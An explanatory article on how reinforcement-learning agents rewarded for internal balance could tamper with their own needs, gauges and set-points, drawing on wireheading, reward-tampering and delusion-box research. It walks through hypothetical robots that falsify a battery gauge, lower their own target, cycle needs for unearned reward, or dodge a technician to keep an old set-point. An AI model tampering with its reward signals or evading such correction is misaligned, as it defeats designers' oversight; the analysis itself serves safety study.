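# Interoceptive tampering: how self-regulating agents could falsify their own needs, and how to prevent it

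## How an agent can be rewarded for internal balance

Interoceptive tampering occurs when an artificial agent interferes with signals that both describe its own internal condition and determine its reward. A robot that earns reward for a full battery can drive to the charger, but if it has access to the battery gauge, it may be able to earn the same reward by making the gauge read "full". The term is not standard, and most published work discusses such shortcuts as wireheading or reward tampering. Interoceptive tampering arises only in agents whose design combines a method from machine learning with ideas from the physiology of hunger, thirst and body temperature.

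### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to increase the sum of future rewards, with later rewards weighted by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward due in t steps is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 due in ten steps adds about 0.35 to the sum.

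Usually the designer writes a reward rule, such as one point for reaching the exit, and that rule is part of the agent's environment. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa et al., 2024) contrasts this with a design that computes the reward inside the agent's body, from information about that body. An agent with this design is called a homeostatic agent, and its reward depends on how close its internal variables, or needs, are to their targets.

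### Interoception, homeostasis and allostasis

Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal condition. For example, stretch sensors in the gut signal how much food has just arrived, while the hormone leptin signals how much energy the body holds as fat (Mehrhof, Fleming and Nord, 2025, *An interoceptive model of energy allostasis linking metabolic and mental health*). A machine's counterparts might be a battery gauge, a thermometer on a motor, or a simulated hunger level stored only as a number in memory. The interoceptive channel is the path by which such a variable reaches the agent and its reward function.

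A channel's reading of an internal variable can differ from the variable's actual value. *Homeostasis after injury* presents a mathematical model of pain and behaviour in a wounded animal, in which the agent has to infer its internal state from noisy observations.

Homeostasis is the regulation that keeps internal variables near a target value, the set-point. In its classical form, the body corrects a deviation after it occurs. Allostasis is regulation that anticipates needs. Sterling (2018), in *Predictive regulation and human design*, argues that prediction is more efficient because it makes errors rarer and smaller, and gives the example of body clocks that switch on the liver before meals and the muscles before exercise. Allostasis can also move the set-point. For example, blood pressure rises before exertion, according to the summary in *Stratodynamics* of the 1988 chapter in which Sterling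 and Eyer introduced allostasis. A shift in the set-point therefore does not prove that something has gone wrong, so tampering that moves the set-point will be hard to tell from healthy regulation.

### Reward as a fall in drive

The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in the 1940s that outcomes are rewarding because they reduce a bodily need. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned that idea into a reward function that a learning algorithm can use. Write $h$ for the internal state, a list with one number per need, and $h^*$ for the set-point. The drive $D(h)$ measures how far the first lies from the second, and it is zero at full balance. Their general formula raises each deviation to a power, adds the results and takes a root of the sum; a simple and common version squares the deviations and leaves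 out the root. The reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next:

$$D(h) = \sum_i (h^*_i - h_i)^2, \qquad r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1})$$

This is the drive-reduction reward. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, uses it for a simulated agent with three needs, each of which starts at 0.5 and has its set-point at 0. The starting drive is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. Suppose that the agent picks up a key and this brings one need down to 0. The drive falls to 0.5, and the agent earns 0.25. (The sum ignores the slow growth of the needs between steps.)

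Because needs are squared, relief is worth more to a more deprived agent. Fully relieving a need of 0.8 gives a reward of 0.64, while fully relieving a need of 0.2 gives 0.04. Going past the set-point raises the drive again and reduces the reward. Keramati and Gutkin show that with suitable exponents the formula also produces risk aversion and competition between needs, in which severe hunger lowers the value of outcomes that serve some other need.

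Their central result is a proof that, for an agent that discounts the future, seeking this reward amounts to seeking physiological stability. The behaviour that collects the most discounted reward is also the behaviour that keeps the discounted sum of deviations smallest. The proof takes a few lines. Add up the rewards along any path that ends at the set-point, and most terms cancel, which leaves

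$$\text{total reward} = D(h_0) - (1-\gamma) \times \text{discounted sum of later drives}$$

The starting drive $D(h_0)$ is fixed, so the agent can raise its total reward only by shrinking the remaining term, which means spending as little time as possible out of balance.

The argument depends entirely on discounting. If γ equals 1, the factor (1 − γ) is zero and the path no longer affects the result. The table applies the formula to the three needs above. Its figures are calculated from the definition, not taken from an experiment.

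| Route back to balance | Drive at successive steps | Total reward, γ = 1 | Total reward, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet all three needs at once | 0.75, 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wait one step, then meet them | 0.75, 0.75, 0 | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| Let every need climb to 1, then meet them | 0.75, 3, 0 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

An agent that does not discount has no reason to prefer the first route to the last, even if a need at 1 is close to fatal. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a possible explanation of why animals discount. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) restate the result, with the same condition, in their review of the field, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*.

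The reward also teaches agents to anticipate disturbances without moving the set-point. Rats lose body heat after an ethanol injection, but if a cue regularly precedes the injection, they learn to counteract the loss in advance. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent in the same situation with a fixed temperature set-point, and it learned to start warming itself at the cue. A designer who wants an agent to anticipate disturbances can therefore often keep the set-point fixed, which gives the agent one fewer thing to tamper with.

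The theorem has acknowledged limits. It assumes a fixed set-point and an agent that observes its internal state fully and without noise. It also describes the best possible policy, so experiments are needed to show what a given training algorithm actually learns. One experimental result is somewhat encouraging. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of defining reward for such agents, and the difference-of-drive form performed best.

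### Charging for imbalance

A designer can also skip the reward for improvement and charge the agent for being out of balance. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes this form:

$$r_t = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, c_H(v_t)$$

Here $v_t$ stands for the internal variables, such as energy, motor strain or the agent's own uncertainty, and $c_H$ is a penalty that grows as these variables leave their preferred ranges. The weight λ sets how much balance matters relative to the task. Unlike Keramati and Gutkin's model, which uses single points, this one applies no penalty anywhere inside the preferred range.

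This imbalance penalty closely resembles penalties used in ordinary engineering. *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (2025) describes combining a task reward with a weighted energy penalty as a common formulation for robots, although that penalty depends on how much energy the robot uses, not on how much it has left.

The two forms differ in how much they reward meeting a need. If the three needs are again at 0.5, the penalty is the squared deviation from 0, and λ is 1, the agent receives a penalty of 0.75 at every step. Meeting one need lowers the penalty to 0.5, a reduction of 0.25 per step for as long as that need stays at 0, or 2.5 over ten steps. The drive-reduction reward would give the agent 0.25 once.

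Even so, the drive-reduction reward and the imbalance penalty favor the same behavior when balance is the only goal. The sum of discounted deviations in Keramati and Gutkin's proof is itself an imbalance penalty with no task reward, so a path that is best under one is best under the other. The two can favor different behavior once a task reward is added. By the formula above, the drive-reduction reward gives lasting imbalance a weight of (1 − γ), which at γ = 0.99 is a hundredth of the weight given by a penalty with λ = 1. An agent with the drive-reduction reward may therefore tolerate a long period of hunger to finish a task that an agent with the penalty would abandon. This comparison is also a calculation, and it assumes that both schemes measure deviation in the same way.

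Candia-Rivera hopes the penalty will prevent an agent from succeeding at its task while its internal balance collapses. Subtracting a penalty can't guarantee this on its own, because a large enough task reward outweighs any finite penalty. The wider framework adds a layer that puts stability ahead of all other rewards. It also has modules for anticipating trouble (the allostatic part) and for exploring within safe limits (the "enactive" part, named after a school of cognitive science that treats thinking as a product of interaction with the world). The machine is meant to monitor its own condition well enough to slow down, ask or stop. For example, an assistant for people with dementia would simplify a task when it infers growing confusion. Candia-Rivera presents the architecture as not yet empirically validated.

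### What such agents are for

The simplest reason to reward a robot for internal balance is that robots break down. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) reports a test in which a four-legged robot carried 3 kg at 1 m/s. A policy trained without a reward for motor temperature overheated a knee motor after 7 minutes. With that reward, the robot walked for more than 26 minutes, until the battery was empty. A household robot would have to divide its time among charging, cooling, repairs and housework, which Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues give as one reason for their work. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026), a navigating agent's motivation rises as its energy reserves fall.

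A machine can look after itself without being a homeostatic agent. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) trained a walking policy that never observes temperature. With this policy, a robot carrying a 5 kg load walked for 174 minutes, compared with 19 for the baseline. The training reward penalised the heat that each way of walking would eventually produce, so the robot learned a cooler gait.

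A second group of researchers wants to understand animals. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues built a simulated four-legged creature that had to balance two nutrients by walking to red and blue food, with the fall in drive as its main reward. By changing the creature's metabolism, they reproduced three patterns biologists have recorded in how real animals compromise when the available food has the wrong mix of nutrients. The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues lists further uses, including a model of cocaine addiction that relies on an allostatic extension of the theory. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) uses the drive-reduction reward to study when one agent will help another.

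Simulated needs can also shape behaviour that has little to do with survival. The social robot in *Context-Awareness and Biologically Inspired Behaviour Based on Attention Mechanisms* (2026) has needs such as feeding so that it will seem alive and people will want to take care of it. Metoyer's agent has a need that only unfamiliar views can satisfy, which encourages it to explore when the task gives no reward until the end. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes testing the reverse, whether agents that receive exploration rewards come to hold their energy level steady in a world where energy is scarce. Metoyer also notes that some researchers favour homeostatic goals for safety, because an agent that seeks enough of something has less reason to take extreme action than one that always seeks more.

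### Wireheading

Each of these uses depends on the signal staying tied to what it measures. In wireheading, an agent breaks that tie by interfering with the reward process to gain reward, instead of doing what the designer meant to encourage. The word comes from science fiction, notably Larry Niven's stories, in which "wireheads" feed electric current into the pleasure centres of their own brains. The fiction has its basis in experiments from the 1950s, in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever to stimulate their brains through an electrode. Metoyer distinguishes wireheading from "farming", in which an agent leaves the reward process alone but repeats a rewarded event in the world, such as dropping a key and picking it up again.

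Keramati and Gutkin's theorem does not protect against interoceptive tampering, because it applies to whatever numbers enter the drive formula and guarantees a stable body only if those numbers describe the body. Their model contains a mild version of the problem. In it, an animal judges food by taste, before digestion has any effect, and they state that reward-seeking stays rational only while taste is an unbiased guide. Saccharin is sweet but has no calories, so the animal is rewarded for eating it even though its need is not relieved. Candia-Rivera similarly warns that an agent can come to optimize its internal signals for their own sake, at the expense of the task or the user.

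In the saccharin case, the error comes from outside the animal, which has not altered its own senses. An artificial agent may be able to alter its own readings, as well as its needs and set-points, because all three can be stored in memory that its actions might change.

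## What each kind of tampering does to the reward

### From the battery to the reward

Suppose a robot has one need, battery charge, on a scale from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). The designer chose a set-point of 0.8, and the battery now holds 0.3. A gauge measures the charge and sends a reading to the robot's computer. The reward function compares the reading with the set-point, which gives a drive of (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25. If the robot docks and charges to 0.8, the drive falls to zero and the reward is 0.25.

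The robot can collect the same reward of 0.25 without charging if its actions can change the gauge reading or the target. Sensor falsification changes the reading to 0.8 while the battery stays at 0.3. Set-point shifting lowers the target to 0.3 while the battery and the reading both stay at 0.3.

Artificial satiation acts on the need itself, at the start of the chain. A real battery is hard to tamper with in this way because its charge rises only when energy flows in. But suppose the designer replaced the gauge with a program that keeps an energy level in memory. The level falls as the motors run and jumps to 0.8 when the robot docks. A robot that can write to that memory can set the level to 0.8 without docking.

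The table follows each route for one step. Its figures come from the definition of the reward, not from an experiment.

| What the robot does | Charge in the battery | Value the reward function receives | Set-point | Drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Docks and charges | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Falsifies the gauge | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.25 |
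| Shifts the set-point | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Resets the stored level | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.25 |

None of the three shortcuts charges the battery, but their effects differ. If the gauge is stuck at 0.8, the drive stays at zero while the battery runs down, and the robot stops without warning. If the set-point is now 0.3, the reward discourages recharging, because returning to 0.8 would raise the drive and give the robot a reward of −0.25. If the robot reset a stored level, that level falls again as the motors run, so the drive returns and the robot can reset the level again.

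A gauge can also be wrong by a constant amount. Suppose that the robot makes it read 0.5 too high. With a true charge of $h$, the drive becomes

$$(0.8 - (h + 0.5))^2 = (0.3 - h)^2$$

which is exactly the drive of a robot with an honest gauge and a set-point of 0.3. A designer who looks only at the rewards cannot tell these two robots apart. They differ in what they know. The robot with the altered gauge overestimates its range whenever it plans a trip, while the robot with the altered set-point still has an accurate reading.

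### Changing the rule or changing its input

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) divides reward tampering into two kinds. The agent can change the rule that turns information into reward (reward-function tampering) or the information that the rule receives (reward-input tampering).

They write the reward as a function of the state with adjustable parameters, and illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One parameter sets the reward for each diamond and another sets the reward for each rock. Each parameter has its own floor tile, and switches between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on that tile. The designer wants the agent to collect only diamonds, but an ordinary reward-maximising agent does best by setting both parameters to +1 and collecting everything.

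A set-point is a parameter of the same sort, so set-point shifting is reward-function tampering. An agent could change other parameters of a homeostatic reward to similar effect. In Candia-Rivera's proposed imbalance penalty, each need has a weight and a preferred range. Setting a need's weight to zero removes it from the penalty, and widening its range far enough makes every state acceptable for that need.

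Sensor falsification is reward-input tampering. Everitt and colleagues give a hypothetical case much like the battery gauge, in which a self-driving car finds a bug that makes its GPS receiver show it at its destination, and it stops driving. They don't count every change in what a sensor records as tampering, since a robot changes what its camera records just by turning its head. An agent tampers when it pushes the relationship between the observation and the facts that matter for the task outside its intended range. The sensor can still be working correctly, as when an agent holds a picture in front of its camera. By the same reasoning, a robot that connects its gauge to a fully charged spare battery is tampering, even though the gauge measures the spare correctly.

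Metoyer puts artificial satiation in the same class. In the experiment, an agent can reset its own needs, which changes the reward function's inputs but not the function itself. Everitt and colleagues did not study homeostatic agents and left incentives arising from intrinsic objectives to future work. The mapping is therefore an analogy, but a close one, because the set-point and the reading both appear explicitly in the reward formula.

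The boundary between falsification and satiation is less clear. In the table, the rows for the falsified gauge and the reset level contain the same numbers. The software doesn't determine whether the stored level is a record of the battery's charge or the need itself. In the first case, the robot has falsified a record, while in the second it has satisfied the need artificially and the reward function has received an accurate report of it.

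This ambiguity will be common, because many proposed needs have no physical quantity behind them. Candia-Rivera defines artificial interoception by a signal's role in controlling the agent, not by its physical origin, and accepts the agent's own uncertainty as an internal variable. A practical way to handle the ambiguity is to ask what the designer wanted the number to track. A stored energy level should track the battery, and an uncertainty estimate should track how often the agent is wrong. Someone can then compare the number with the actual battery level or error rate, which exposes the tampering however it is classified.

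### The causal path test

Everitt and colleagues also give a test for whether an agent could have a reason to tamper. They draw the agent's situation as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect the agent's actions, the things those actions affect, and the rewards. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. So the agent can have such a goal for a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from an action, through that variable, to a reward.

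The robot's intended chain runs from docking to charge to reading to drive to reward. If the robot can change the gauge's settings, a second chain runs from action to gauge to reading to reward, bypassing the battery. If it can write to the set-point, a third chain runs from action to set-point to drive to reward. If the set-point is instead stored in memory that no action can affect, the link from action to set-point disappears, and the robot has no incentive to change the set-point, however capable it is.

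The test can rule out an incentive but can't establish one, because a chain of arrows shows only that an effect is possible. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a reward function that already assigns the maximum to every state, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. A homeostatic agent comes close to this whenever it is in balance. If the charge and the target are both 0.8, the drive is already zero, and the agent gains nothing by altering the gauge until the battery starts to drain. The diagram also doesn't show whether a particular training algorithm will find a route that increases the reward.

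A second result is that if a variable affects the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. For example, a robot that uses a separate gauge only to plan trips would have a reason to keep that gauge accurate.

Homeostatic agents often use one channel for both observation and reward. Metoyer's agent, for example, observes the same needs that determine its reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that sharing a channel weakens the incentive to tamper, because an agent that corrupts the input to its reward also loses information that it needs. If the reward function has its own gauge, the robot could falsify that gauge and keep an accurate one for planning. Sharing a channel doesn't discourage set-point shifting, because moving the target leaves every reading intact. On this reasoning, a robot that could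 reach both the gauge and the set-point would do better to move the set-point.

### Scoring a target that moves

The table lists a reward of 0.25 for shifting the set-point, but that figure assumes a particular design choice. If the set-point changes during a step, the designer has to decide which set-point to use for the drive before the step and which for the drive after it.

Keramati and Gutkin's formula does not settle this, because their set-point is fixed. In the allostatic extension that Yoshida and colleagues mention, the set-point is under dynamic control, so the choice matters a great deal. The two obvious rules are:

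$$\text{own-target rule:}\quad r_t = (h^*_t - h_t)^2 - (h^*_{t+1} - h_{t+1})^2$$

$$\text{earlier-target rule:}\quad r_t = (h^*_t - h_t)^2 - (h^*_t - h_{t+1})^2$$

The consequences below are calculations from these two formulas, and no experiment has been cited for them because the algebra is enough.

Under the own-target rule, each state is compared with the set-point in force at that moment. Moving the target onto the present state reduces the drive to zero and gives a one-time reward equal to the whole drive, which is 0.25 for the robot. Without discounting, the terms still cancel as they do with a fixed set-point, so the total reward is the starting drive minus the final drive. The robot can keep lowering its target as the battery drains until it is empty, and its total reward will still be 0.25.

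That is also the total for a robot that charges properly, so without discounting the two do equally well. With discounting, moving the target does better because its reward comes sooner. If γ is 0.9 and the robot needs five steps to reach the charger and get its reward, the discounted reward for charging is 0.25 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.15. Moving the target gives a reward of 0.25 immediately.

The earlier-target rule looks like a simple fix. Both states in a step are compared with the old set-point, so moving the target while the charge stays the same pays nothing. But the rule opens a cycle. Start with the state and the target both at 0:

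| Step | State afterwards | Target afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the target to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Move the state to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Move the target back to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Move the state back to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent is back where it started, has earned a reward of 2, and can repeat the cycle forever. Each time the target moves, the drive jumps from 0 to 1. The rule doesn't penalize the agent for this increase, but rewards it in full for removing it. With γ = 0.9, the endless cycle is worth about 4.7 to an agent that began in perfect balance. Under the own-target rule, the same agent could never earn more than zero in total.

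For the robot, the cycle means charging and draining the battery for no purpose. Moving between 0.3 and 0.8 yields a reward of 0.25 in each direction. The robot can repeat this indefinitely, so a change meant to prevent a single unearned reward allows an unlimited number of them. The reward responds to real changes in the battery, and the gauge can be accurate, yet the robot spends its time creating needs in order to relieve them.

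Work on reward shaping supports the own-target rule. Shaping adds extra reward to guide a learner. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state a score, called a potential, and the extra reward is the change in that score. The negative of the drive can serve as a potential, a connection that Yoshida and colleagues note. Early proofs that this kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged assumed that each state's potential stays fixed. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) set out to remove this limitation in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. The version with changing potentials matches the own-target rule because its extra reward, as *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it, compares the present state's potential at time t with the next state's potential at time t + 1.

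*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the conditions for this guarantee. If the potential depends on anything besides the state and the time, the agent's state must include that information, so a movable set-point must be part of the state. In a task that ends, the final potential must not depend on the agent's last action. A homeostatic agent breaks this condition if its final drive counts toward the reward without adjustment, because the agent can lower that drive by moving the set-point just before the task ends.

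The drive-reduction reward also differs slightly from pure shaping, which multiplies the later potential by γ. Writing $D_t$ for the drive at step t, the reward splits into two parts:

$$D_t - D_{t+1} = (D_t - \gamma D_{t+1}) - (1-\gamma) D_{t+1}$$

The part in the first brackets is pure shaping, which doesn't affect which policy is best under the conditions above. The rest is a small penalty for lasting imbalance, weighted by (1 − γ). In a task without an end, the only incentive to move the target is therefore to avoid this penalty.

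An imbalance penalty with λ = 1 gives the robot a much stronger incentive to move the target, because doing so spares it a penalty equal to the full deviation at every step. But a penalty is at best zero, so the agent can't gain from the kind of cycle that the earlier-target rule allows.

### When is it legitimate to move a set-point?

Some agents are designed to move their own set-points. *[Social] Allostasis* (Khan, 2025) simulates groups of six artificial animals that need energy and company. An animal's urge to eat grows with the gap between its energy and its set-point, and with the amount of food in view. The energy set-point stays at 0.7 in the basic version, but in the allostatic version it moves in response to a stress signal modelled on the hormone cortisol. The signal rises when needs are far from their targets and there is little food or company in sight, and the set-point falls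 by twice as much as the signal rises.

Suppose the signal rises by 0.05. The target drops from 0.7 to 0.6, so an animal with an energy of 0.5 is now short by 0.1 instead of 0.2, although it has eaten nothing. Arithmetically, this is set-point shifting, yet it seems to help the animals survive. Khan ran each condition 24 times for 30,000 steps, in worlds where the food supply was steady, changed gradually or changed abruptly. Animals with a movable target lived about 13% longer than animals with a fixed one, although the uncertainty range was 0.3% to 26%. In a third version, friendly contact also made the animals harder to stress, and they lived about 29% longer than those with fixed targets.

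Survival is a useful measure here because it does not depend on the set-point: an animal survives while its energy is above zero. Khan also measured stability, as the average distance between the needs and their set-points. That measure is much weaker evidence, since a target that moves toward the state improves the score even if the body is no better off. (On stability, the difference between the plain allostatic animals and those with fixed targets was not statistically significant.)

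Khan's animals have no incentive to exploit the arrangement, because they respond to deficits and cues and do not learn from reward, but a reward learner in the same body would have one. The stress signal depends on the food the animal can see, and its field of view is narrow, so a hungry animal could raise the signal by turning away from food. Its target would then fall, and under the own-target rule it would be rewarded for the reduction in drive. This is an inference from the model's equations, not something Khan tested. An agent may therefore be able to shift a set-point without writing to it, by feeding misleading information to the mechanism that adjusts it.

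The model limits how far this could go, because the set-point cannot fall below 0.5 and drifts back toward 0.7. Once the stress signal is steady, the drift removes half of any displacement in about 700 steps.

But such limits don't guarantee a healthy result. *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) models a set-point that also has upper and lower bounds and recovers over time. Each dose of cocaine is rewarding because it raises an internal variable toward its target, but it also raises the target slightly. The model reproduces an experiment in which rats with one hour of access a day kept their intake stable, while rats with six hours escalated. The target has time to recover between short sessions, but with long access it keeps rising, and the animal needs more of the drug to reach it. This differs from set-point shifting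 in the sense used here, because the target moves away from the animal's present state and makes the deficit larger. Still, the agent's own behaviour moves the set-point within fixed bounds, with bad consequences.

Everitt and colleagues define tampering by the designer's assumptions. A designer expects the reward function to match the intended one as long as certain conditions hold, and the agent tampers if it influences the function by breaking those conditions. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the reward function starts out wrong, and a user corrects it when the agent walks past. The conditions are that the agent does not step on the parameter tiles or go around the user. The agent is therefore tampering if it avoids the user to keep its reward function unchanged, but not if it lets the user change it.

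The same would hold for the robot. If a technician lowers the charge target from 0.8 to 0.6 to protect an ageing battery, the change is legitimate, and a robot that dodges the technician to keep the old target is tampering. So nobody can identify tampering from the numbers without knowing which part of the system counts as the reward function and how the designer meant it to change.

When a set-point moves, a designer therefore needs to check separately whether it moved as intended and whether the body is better off by a measure that does not use the set-point, such as how long the robot runs before its battery goes flat. A robot that rewrites its own target to a sensible value has tampered, even though it may run for longer as a result. A rule can also work exactly as designed and still harm the agent, like the one in the cocaine model.

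## How the incentive differs from wireheading in standard reinforcement learning

A homeostatic agent and an ordinary reward maximiser can both gain by interfering with their reward, but the homeostatic agent gains far less if it is rewarded for reducing its drive. An ordinary agent that takes control of its reward can collect the maximum at every step for as long as it runs. An agent with the drive-reduction reward can never collect more in total than its starting drive, however often it tampers. This limit comes from how the designer turns needs into reward. Other homeostatic rewards lack it, and some let an agent gain nearly as much from tampering as an ordinary agent can.

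### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) presents the classic argument that a reward maximiser will tamper. It describes a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and its surroundings. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, which runs a program the agent can rewrite. The program initially leaves observations unchanged. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and can also replace the program. The agent is idealised and based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an optimal learner, which no real computer could run.

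The reward lies between 0 and 1 and arrives as part of what the agent observes, so the agent can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't know for certain that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box, and $r$ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step, because the agent gets 1 if the box exists and, at worst, 0 if it doesn't. Leaving the box alone is worth at most $P \cdot r + (1 - P)$. The second term is a generous allowance for honest behaviour, since it supposes that a world without the box would pay the full 1. The agent uses the box once the first value exceeds the second:

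$$P > P \cdot r + (1 - P), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad P > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

With $r = 0.5$, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. An agent that earns 0.9 per step must be about 91% sure that the box exists, while an agent that earns nothing must be only 50% sure. The allowance is generous, so real thresholds would usually be lower. If honest behaviour earns $r$ whether or not the box exists, the condition becomes $P > r$, and the agent with $r = 0.5$ prefers the box if it is more than 50% sure the box exists.

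Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to reach the certainty threshold. They call their reasoning "arguments" rather than proofs, and Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, agrees that the arguments are incomplete as proofs. Hibbard also points out that the arguments don't depend on how the agent assigns probabilities to its future, so they apply to many reward maximisers besides AIXI. The arguments describe what an ideal agent would choose, which is weaker evidence about what a training algorithm would learn.

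The reward maximiser has to falsify only its reward and can leave its other observations alone. Ring and Orseau compare this to drug use, except that the agent can still reason and see the world.

Ring and Orseau also consider three agents with other aims. A prediction-seeking agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation, so it programs the box to produce a sequence it can always predict. A goal-seeking agent scores 1 a single time, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and it uses the box to produce those observations. Both agents cut themselves off from the real world. A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It learns little from a signal it wrote itself, so the best version of this agent does not use the box consistently. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for a general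 artificial intelligence. Hibbard objects that its aim is too specialised for the range of jobs people will want machines to do.

The goal-seeking agent most resembles a homeostatic agent, because the box can't increase its total reward. The agent can reach the goal only once, and the box only lets it fake success sooner. In this model, the reward halves with each step of delay, so the agent uses the box when $P$ exceeds $2^{b-a}$, where $b$ is the number of steps needed to fake success and $a$ is the number needed to achieve it. If faking takes one step and real success takes five, the threshold is $2^{-4}$, or about 6%. Limiting the total reward therefore doesn't remove the incentive to tamper, because an impatient agent still gains by getting the same reward earlier.

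When the reward has no upper limit, the incentive to tamper can be very large. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents of this kind, includes a small grid with one tile that lets an agent alter its sensors. After visiting it, the agent can make every reward read as the largest whole number that the programming language JavaScript can handle safely, about 10^16. This is far more than the agent could get by any route through the grid without tampering.

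### Why relief runs out

The drive-reduction reward behaves differently because it pays for changes in drive. With $D_t$ as the drive at step $t$, the rewards over an episode of $T$ steps add up to

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T$$

The drives in between cancel, so the sum equals the starting drive $D_0$ minus the final drive. Since a drive can't be negative, the sum can't exceed $D_0$.

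Nothing in this derivation depends on how the drives came about. If an agent resets its needs, it puts a zero into the sequence, and the terms cancel as before. Metoyer uses this to prove that the limit holds for every policy, with or without tampering. For three needs that start at 0.5, the limit is 0.75. Metoyer also proves a version for agents that discount:

$$\text{discounted total} = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\left(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-2} D_{T-1}\right) - \gamma^{T-1} D_T$$

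This extends the identity behind Keramati and Gutkin's theorem to episodes that end out of balance. The last term is a penalty for any drive left at the end. Since neither subtracted term can be negative, the upper limit is again the starting drive.

With discounting, an agent reaches the limit only if it brings its drive to zero on the first step and keeps it there. An honest agent can rarely do that, because it has to get to the food or the charger first. An agent that can reset its needs at will can do it easily. The same limit applies to both agents, but the tamperer comes closer to it.

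An agent gains no net reward by repeatedly resetting its needs as they grow back. Suppose that all three needs start at zero and each grows by 0.01 per step. After ten steps each need is at 0.1 and the drive is 0.03, so a reset gives a reward of 0.03. But the agent has already lost 0.03 during those ten steps, because a rise in drive counts as a negative reward. The total over the cycle is zero, and with discounting it is slightly negative, because the losses come first.

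In Metoyer's environments, agents with a task get a reward of between 0.1 and 1 for finishing it, with more for a faster finish. The limit means that an agent that doesn't finish can get at most 0.75 in total over an episode. If there is a way of finishing that gets a total of more than 0.75, the best policy finishes the task. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each of two environments and found one in every layout, at every rate of need growth used in training. This result applies only to the best possible policy, however, and most of the agents Metoyer trained with a reset action failed the task.

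Tampering can improve an agent's total reward by more than the maximum total of 0.75, because the total without tampering can be negative. If an agent does nothing while its three needs climb to their maximum of 1, its final drive is 3 and its total reward is 0.75 − 3 = −2.25. A tamperer can get 0.75, which is 3 more. With these needs, no policy can beat another by more than 3, whatever the discount factor or episode length, because the total can't rise above the starting drive or fall below the starting drive minus the largest possible drive. This bound is calculated from Metoyer's identity and requires each need to have a maximum. If hunger could grow without limit, the advantage of tampering could too.

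### What tampering is worth under each reward

The table compares three rewards over 640 steps, the length of the longest episode in Metoyer's main environment. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that tampers successfully receives 1 per step and would otherwise receive nothing. Under the two homeostatic rewards, the agent has three needs that would stay at 0.5 without tampering. All the figures are calculations.

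| Reward | What tampering yields | Total without discounting | Total with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, up to 1 per step | 1 at every step | 640 | 99.8 |
| Imbalance penalty, λ = 1 | Avoids a charge of 0.75 at every step | 480 | 74.9 |
| Drive-reduction reward | 0.75 once, then nothing | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The exact numbers depend on arbitrary units. If a designer multiplied the drive-reduction reward by a thousand, tampering would yield 750. How the totals grow with time matters more. Without discounting, doubling the episode's length doubles the first two totals and leaves the third unchanged. With discounting, tampering yields about 100 times as much under the penalty as under the drive-reduction reward. This factor is 1/(1 − γ), and the penalty also gives more weight to lasting imbalance by the same factor.

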